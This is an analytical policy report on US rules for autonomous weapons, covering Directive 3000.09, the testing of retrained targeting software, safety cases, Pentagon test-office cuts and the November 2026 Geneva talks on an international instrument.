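Directive 3000.09 requires tests after any change to a weapon to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The tests include a regression test, which runs the new version through cases that the old one passed. They also cover any new operating state, such as searching, tracking or returning home. The Congressional Research Service's primer on the policy gives machine learning as an example of what can change a system's operating state and require it to be tested again.

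Describing software by its operating states works better for hand-written software than for learned software. Retraining a drone's camera model adds no states, and the drone still switches from searching to tracking when it detects a target. But the model may now mistake a school bus for a target. The list of states is the same before and after retraining, so catching this error depends almost entirely on the regression test and which images it includes.

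Under the directive, a change to a system leads to tests. A Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 on approving counter-drone systems, the jammers, guns and interceptors that troops use against small drones, sets the opposite default. Once a system has passed its safety review, officials may not repeat the review unless a material change creates new risk, so somebody must first show that the change matters.

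This is sensible because a second board's review of the same evidence about the same gun adds little, and waiting for it leaves troops without protection. The meaning of "material" is also fairly clear for a gun whose software stays fixed. A new barrel or a more powerful round would count, but a new coat of paint would not.

It is much less clear which changes to a learning system are material. If every retraining counts, a system that updates weekly needs a review every week, and the memorandum saves no time. If retraining never counts, the approval could cover software that behaves quite differently from what the reviewers saw. The workable reading is to count a change as material if it alters what the system does in cases that could hurt someone, which people can only learn by testing it. The bar on repeat reviews is therefore reasonable if the regression tests continue and a bad result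 reopens the review, but dangerous if officials take it as permission to skip the tests as well.

Suppose the makers of a counter-drone gun retrain it to recognise a new type of attack drone. On 10,000 stored recordings, the old version was right 9,900 times and the new one is right 9,950 times. The new version may have reached that score by correcting 80 old errors and introducing 30 new ones. If those 30 all involve friendly helicopters, the change is material. The total score can't show this, so the makers have to compare the versions case by case and have someone examine the new errors.

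### Partial answers

Regression tests of this kind are quick, because a computer can run thousands of recordings overnight. They are probably a unit's best protection when it must update software within a day or two, but they can only catch the loss of an ability that somebody thought to record. Testers also have to withhold the recordings from the supplier, since a model trained on them would pass without having improved. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that key agencies do not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, so each project team may have to work out such precautions itself.

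Simulation can supply the thousands of trials that testers don't have time to fly. Testers can check a simulator by using it to predict the result of each field trial beforehand, then comparing the prediction with what happened. If its predictions match 100 real flights, they can place some trust in it for similar flights, but by the rule of three it could still be missing something that happens on up to 3 percent of them. Even a million simulated flights would not reveal a problem that the simulator leaves out. Raytheon's Patriot trainer, for example, could not produce the false tracks that crews encountered in Iraq.

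GAO recommends a related tool called a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a system that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations after finding that Pentagon policy did not fully follow leading practice in four areas: using digital twins, involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' feedback (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025).

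Another approach is to restrict what a machine may learn in the field. Engineers can let a drone adjust its motor commands to a bent propeller but freeze the part that recognises targets. This has the strongest theoretical support of the partial answers, since mathematicians have proved that errors in some adaptive controllers stay bounded if the settings stay within fixed limits. Testers can then concentrate on the extremes of the permitted range. However, these restrictions make the machine less adaptable, and a frozen recognition model will be wrong about a new decoy until someone retrains it. Run-time assurance can similarly restrain the vehicle's movements, but it can't correct a wrong identification.

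Software can also check for inputs that don't resemble its training data, and hand over to a person or hold fire when it finds one. A common method is to measure how far a new picture lies from the training pictures, using the network's internal description of each. It works well on some tests and fails strangely on others. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of picture they had trained on.

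Setting the alarm's threshold is hard too. If the alarm goes off wrongly for 1 percent of ordinary pictures and the camera takes ten a second, the operator gets a false alarm every ten seconds and will soon ignore the alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but the alarm then misses more of the strange pictures.

A slower kind of monitoring checks the system's results over weeks. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* (2023) quotes GAO's warning that a deployed AI system "needs to be continuously monitored" in case new data are harming its performance. If a recognition model's error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and troops use it 50 times a day, they should see an error about every two days instead of every three weeks. A competent team would notice within two weeks, but only if it could recognize the errors. That is harder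 with an attack drone, which destroys itself and most of the evidence.

### Safety cases

British defence uses safety cases to bring such evidence together. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that, in the words of the relevant defence standard, "a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment". It starts with a claim, such as that a drone will not attack a bus, then breaks it into smaller claims and sets out the tests, calculations or procedures that support each one.

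A safety case helps with machines that change because engineers can trace which parts of its argument an update affects. The claim that the drone stays inside its area may depend on a geofence that runs on a separate processor, so retraining the camera model does not affect that claim. The claim that the drone recognises buses depends on tests of the old model, so it is unsupported until the new model passes them. A safety case can therefore define a "material" change as one that removes the support for a claim on which somebody's safety depends.

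The safety case method has failed badly at least once. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people who compiled it assumed from the start that an aircraft which had flown for 30 years must be safe.

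A safety case is therefore only as good as the people who look for flaws in it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes an outside panel that has advised, scrutinised and challenged the ministry on AI ethics since 2021. The panel is useful for policy, but it cannot replace an engineer with the time and standing to tell a project team that its evidence is weak.

### Half a test office

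The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, does much of that job. The office's staff judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and they do not answer to the people who buy them. Directive 3000.09 also makes the director responsible for overseeing test standards for autonomous weapons, including those for changes made after the first operational tests.

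In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous government staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely, since each armed service has its own test organisations, but these report to the leaders of the service that wants the weapon.

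The later effects are hard to measure because tests that were never run leave no results. GAO's December 2025 findings show that test policy needed work seven months after the cuts, but not that the cuts were to blame. The effect on capacity is clearer, because the Pentagon has halved the central office that sets testing standards just as it prepares to buy large numbers of machines that change after testing. A fixed weapon needs one big operational test and then occasional attention, but when a machine changes every week, somebody has to judge every week whether the old evidence still holds. The Senate committee's draft for a robotics command would let the command run its own operational tests, which would add testers but place them under the organization buying the machines.

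### The cost of waiting

Hegseth argued in a January 2026 speech, quoted by KJZZ, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He has a serious point, since a counter-drone system can't protect soldiers while it is still in testing. In January 2024, a single attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan.

There was a longer delay during the Iraq war. In February 2005 Marines in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 trucks built to withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such trucks its top purchase until May 2007, and bombs killed American troops throughout the two years between. The delay happened because Marine officials had decided to rely on armoured Humvees, not because of testing. Once the Pentagon bought the trucks, it tested them while the factories were already shipping them.

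Immature technology causes delays too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver weapon systems quickly and within budget, and suggests that requiring mature technologies would reduce delays. If so, early testing can save time by showing which technologies aren't ready.

How long to test a weapon before fielding it depends on how much harm its mistakes would do. A hypothetical counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month. Troops would use it 30 times a month, and testers can run 300 trials a month. If the first month of trials produces no failures, the worst plausible failure rate is 1 percent. Waiting for 3,000 trials would take nine more months, during which 18 soldiers would die whom the gun would have saved. If troops got the gun after the first month instead, they would use it 270 times in those nine months, and at a 1 percent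 failure rate it would fire at the wrong thing 2.7 times. Fielding it early would save lives on balance unless the average mistake killed about seven people or more.

Troops at a desert outpost, where the gun might mistakenly hit a friendly drone, should have it now. Troops near an airport, where it might hit an airliner with 150 people aboard, should wait or keep the gun in a mode where a person approves each shot. Both answers rely on the estimate of two lives a month, which probably comes from people who want the gun fielded and needs checking like any other claim.

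Early fielding can also keep producing evidence. Each of the 270 uses is a trial in real conditions, as long as someone records what the gun fired at, finds out whether the target was correct, and has the authority to withdraw the gun. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would keep such records.

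## Directive 3000.09 and the attempts to set limits

Before some autonomous weapons can enter service, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapons' surroundings, the data they receive and how troops use them. The department issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered another revision within 90 days. Diplomats have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years.

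### What the directive requires

US policy allows the military to develop and use autonomous weapons and does not require anyone to control them manually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). News reports often misdescribe the policy as a ban on these weapons, or as a rule that a person must control every attack.

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon. For example, a commander might confirm that the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, then launch a missile that may attack any ship it finds there in the next ten minutes. The commander has judged that any of those ships is a lawful target, even though nobody approves the particular ship the missile attacks. The same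 launch in a busy strait would involve almost no judgment about what the missile might hit.

"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, considers this standard too weak and wants "meaningful human control" instead. The government answered in a 2018 white paper that the appropriate level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Another white paper that year argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians.

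The government is right that a gun shooting down missiles and a drone hunting trucks need different amounts of supervision. But a standard this flexible is hard to fail, since it sets no minimum level of human judgment. The campaigners' phrase has the same weakness, because "meaningful" is no easier to measure than "appropriate".

The directive is firmer about time and area. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone whose link is jammed can't get that input, so it may continue only while it stays within those limits, even if it is resilient enough to keep operating beyond them.

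Weapons must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it doesn't give a number, which testers need to know how many trials without a failure are enough. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

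### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

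Before development, the officials check that the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they want evidence that trained operators can understand the weapon and switch its functions on and off. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found in use.

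A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though they still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The table applies the exemptions to some imaginary systems.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
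|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives on a truck its pilot has selected | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| Missile battery that defends a staffed base against a mass attack, while an operator watches | No | Supervised local defence against equipment |
| Gun that protects a crewless ship from attack drones, while an operator watches | No | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel |
| Jammer that picks out enemy drones and cuts their links | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
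| The same base's guns, set to fire at approaching people | Yes | People are not equipment |
| Swarm that searches a district for any tank of one model | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not defending anything |

The second row describes roughly what Patriot batteries were doing in 2003, when they killed three allied airmen. "Materiel", the directive's word for equipment, includes aircraft, even crewed ones. A defence against a mass attack has to be automatic, but the 2003 deaths show that a defensive purpose does not make a weapon low-risk. A senior reviewer might have asked why the missile-classification rule was broad enough to include a Tornado jet coming in to land.

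The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. A weapon that receives a waiver must still meet the requirements for human judgment, testing and compliance with the law of war. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier law requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

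These reports go to congressional committees, so the public may learn little from them. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons. Just Security names Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one project that could eventually cross the threshold.

### Tanks that scatter

The definitions matter in Just Security's example, where a tank formation scatters in the 20 minutes between its sighting and the swarm's arrival. A swarm that attacks only the original formation is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, but one that hunts for any tank of that model needs both reviews. The brigade needs to know which category covers a swarm that searches for the scattered tanks.

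At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Suppose the circle also contains five vehicles that the software could mistake for them, such as armoured ambulances.

The directive treats some missiles that find their targets after launch as semi-autonomous. The crew must use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If a seeker looks once at 3 square kilometres of this circle, it has about one chance in 20 of seeing one of the five wrong vehicles. A swarm that searches the whole circle will pass over all five. It is then searching for a type of vehicle, regardless of what the commander approved, and according to Just Security it is unclear whether that commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

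The rule on time and area deals with this better than the definition does. If the swarm still has a link, it can report that the formation has broken up and request new instructions. Without a link, it should stop once it can no longer do what the commander intended. Because software can't read intentions, the commander has to express them as numerical limits before launch. For example, the approval might lapse for any tank more than 2 kilometres from where the aircraft detected it.

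A tank at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2 kilometres in four minutes, so this limit would protect most of the tanks as well as the ambulances. A commander could reasonably set a much wider limit in an empty desert where every vehicle is an enemy tank, but even 2 kilometres may be too far near a town.

### The Altius and the word "intended"

Anduril's Altius drones are technically able to do more on their own than their operators allow. An Altius is semi-autonomous as long as an operator approves each target. The directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers those without any mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", so it depends on the intended use rather than on what the software could do.

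This rule is practical because almost any armed drone with a camera and a computer could choose its own targets after a software update, and senior officials can't review everything that a weapon might become. The directive also makes combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field such as space, responsible for keeping weapons within their exemptions. A commander who wanted an Altius to choose targets would first need approval from senior officials.

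Enforcing the rule is much harder, because troops in combat will be tempted to change the settings when the link keeps failing. The evidence on the Altius comes from marketing material and a three-year-old interview, so its current settings may be different.

A case from Libya shows how difficult it is to establish afterwards whether a weapon acted autonomously. A UN report in 2021 described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. The drone's design doesn't settle the dispute, because it allows strikes with or without an operator. A protected record of the mode in use at each launch would do so, at least for investigators with access to it.

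### Software that chooses for the weapons

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A command program could find fifty possible targets, assign a drone to each and show the plan to an officer, who approves it by pressing one button. Each drone would look semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it was given, but the directive may not cover the program that chose the targets.

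Just Security raises the same problem with "agentic warfare", a term the US company Scale AI uses for warfare in which AI agents plan and carry out multistep actions. It adds that AI already automates or advises on parts of the targeting process in the war in Iran. CSIS has proposed counting command software as a weapon system, which would bring it under the directive's rules.

Defenders of the present rule can object that the officer has selected the targets by pressing the button, but that depends on the time available. With two minutes for fifty targets, the officer has 2.4 seconds for each, barely enough to read a label. With an hour, the officer has 72 seconds for each, enough to look at a picture and reject a few of the targets.

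A more serious objection is that the rule would cover too much. A program that proposes targets may also schedule fuel deliveries and forecast the weather, and two rounds of senior approval are better suited to a missile than to software that changes every week. A narrower rule, covering only the parts that propose targets or assign weapons to them, would avoid most of these problems. Engineers would have to keep those parts separate from the rest, which would also make them easier to test.

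According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine shows that it expects AI to take over more of the initiative. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets, but that assurance covers only current practice. Directive 3000.09 would not stop the department from changing that practice, because it permits an offensive weapon to start attacks under human supervision once the weapon has passed both senior reviews.

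### The revision due in September

NSPM-11, which the White House signed on 5 June 2026, required a revised directive by 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published one, and the 2023 text still seems to apply. The revision may be late, or it may exist but not be public. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but the Pentagon does not have to share that notice with anyone else.

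NSPM-11 says little about what should change. The new version must reflect the rapid development of AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's other policies. The Pentagon must then review it every year. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, takes a very negative view of the memorandum as a whole, as the title of its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) shows. A summary accompanying Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment says the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. Neither point shows whether the senior reviews will become stricter or looser.

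Just Security proposes a modest update that keeps the existing categories but has the Pentagon state how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and which category planning agents belong in. That seems the right priority, because the scattered tanks and the command program are both borderline cases for definitions that otherwise work. New categories would have borderline cases too, and manufacturers and troops would have to learn a new system from scratch.

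The Pentagon has moved faster on buying and organising these weapons than on updating the rules for them. Vincent reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt, the effort to build an Autonomous Warfare Command, set 4 December as the date for sending implementation guidance to the forces. Units may therefore receive instructions for expanding their use of autonomous machines before they receive the updated rules on armed ones.

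Congress could set its own rules. In summer 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. Section 917 of the bill would create the rival Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with a component in each service and dedicated career paths. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the new command would have less authority over purchases than the one Hegseth wants. The provision covers who buys and tests the machines but does not specify what they may attack.

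The House had no matching provision, so whether this one survived depended on negotiations over the final text. The authorisation was still a bill on 17 November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats had won both chambers two weeks earlier and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, with Adam Smith and Jack Reed in line to lead the House and Senate armed services committees. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, and the new committees would have to start again.

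### The talks in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal expert group followed in 2017. In 2023 the members told the group to work out, by consensus, the elements of an instrument, which could be anything from a binding treaty to a set of guidelines. Delegations were still discussing the draft in March 2026 (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

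The main proposal would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict others.

A ban on targeting people would not affect most air defence, which targets missiles and aircraft. It might not have covered the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because Ukrainian investigators believe its software was searching for objects such as propane tanks. Existing law protects civilian petrol stations whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

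The ban on unpredictable weapons bears more directly on machines that adapt. A drone that compensates for a torn wing flies in a way nobody has tested, but it may still attack only the target its operator chose. If its recognition software learns during the mission, what it might attack can change. A workable rule would forbid this learning but allow the drone to adapt how it flies, and the word "unpredictable" does not distinguish between the two.

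Support looks very different depending on what states are asked to support:

- In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for the negotiation of an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.
- Over 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, according to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) in August.
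- About 30 countries have called for a complete ban in advance, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

The United States does not support a ban. In 2023 it issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. The declaration has no legal force, so a government can join without giving up any weapon.

### Five days in November

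Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the convention's review conference in November 2026 to open negotiations. The conference began badly on Monday 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording of the proposed mandate through the week:

| When | What states would have agreed to do |
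|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every key term in dispute and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
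| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument |

The final text gives the experts two years. They must also recommend whether the result should be legally binding, which was the main point of disagreement.

Løvold blames Russia and the United States. He reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but he says little about the United States beyond claiming that both countries gradually weakened the text. He also works for Lex International, an advocacy group, and the last sessions were held behind closed doors. The Associated Press article *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* also reports complaints about Russian obstruction, but these too come from campaigners, including the founder of Løvold's group.

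The convention makes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision, and agreement would be difficult even with more goodwill. If each member were 99 percent likely to accept a text and decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 28 percent of the time (0.99¹²⁸). In practice governments influence one another, but that influence can also work against agreement, since a state that dislikes a text can wait for a more powerful one to reject it.

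The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross's judgment seems more accurate, because the new mandate postpones the decision on binding rules and lets both opponents veto it. Nakamitsu is right that a binding instrument is still possible, and the members have at least agreed to produce a text.

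A treaty would also be hard to verify for aircraft like the Altius. Inspectors can count missiles or examine a chemical plant, but an aircraft that asks for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single setting. States could still agree to keep records of each attack and investigate suspected violations, as some of them will have to do anyway under the law of war. But they would have to trust one another's records, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

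Løvold concludes that supporters will have to negotiate outside the convention. Supporters of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines did so after consensus talks within the convention had produced weaker rules. They got a full ban within about a year, but neither Russia nor the United States joined it.
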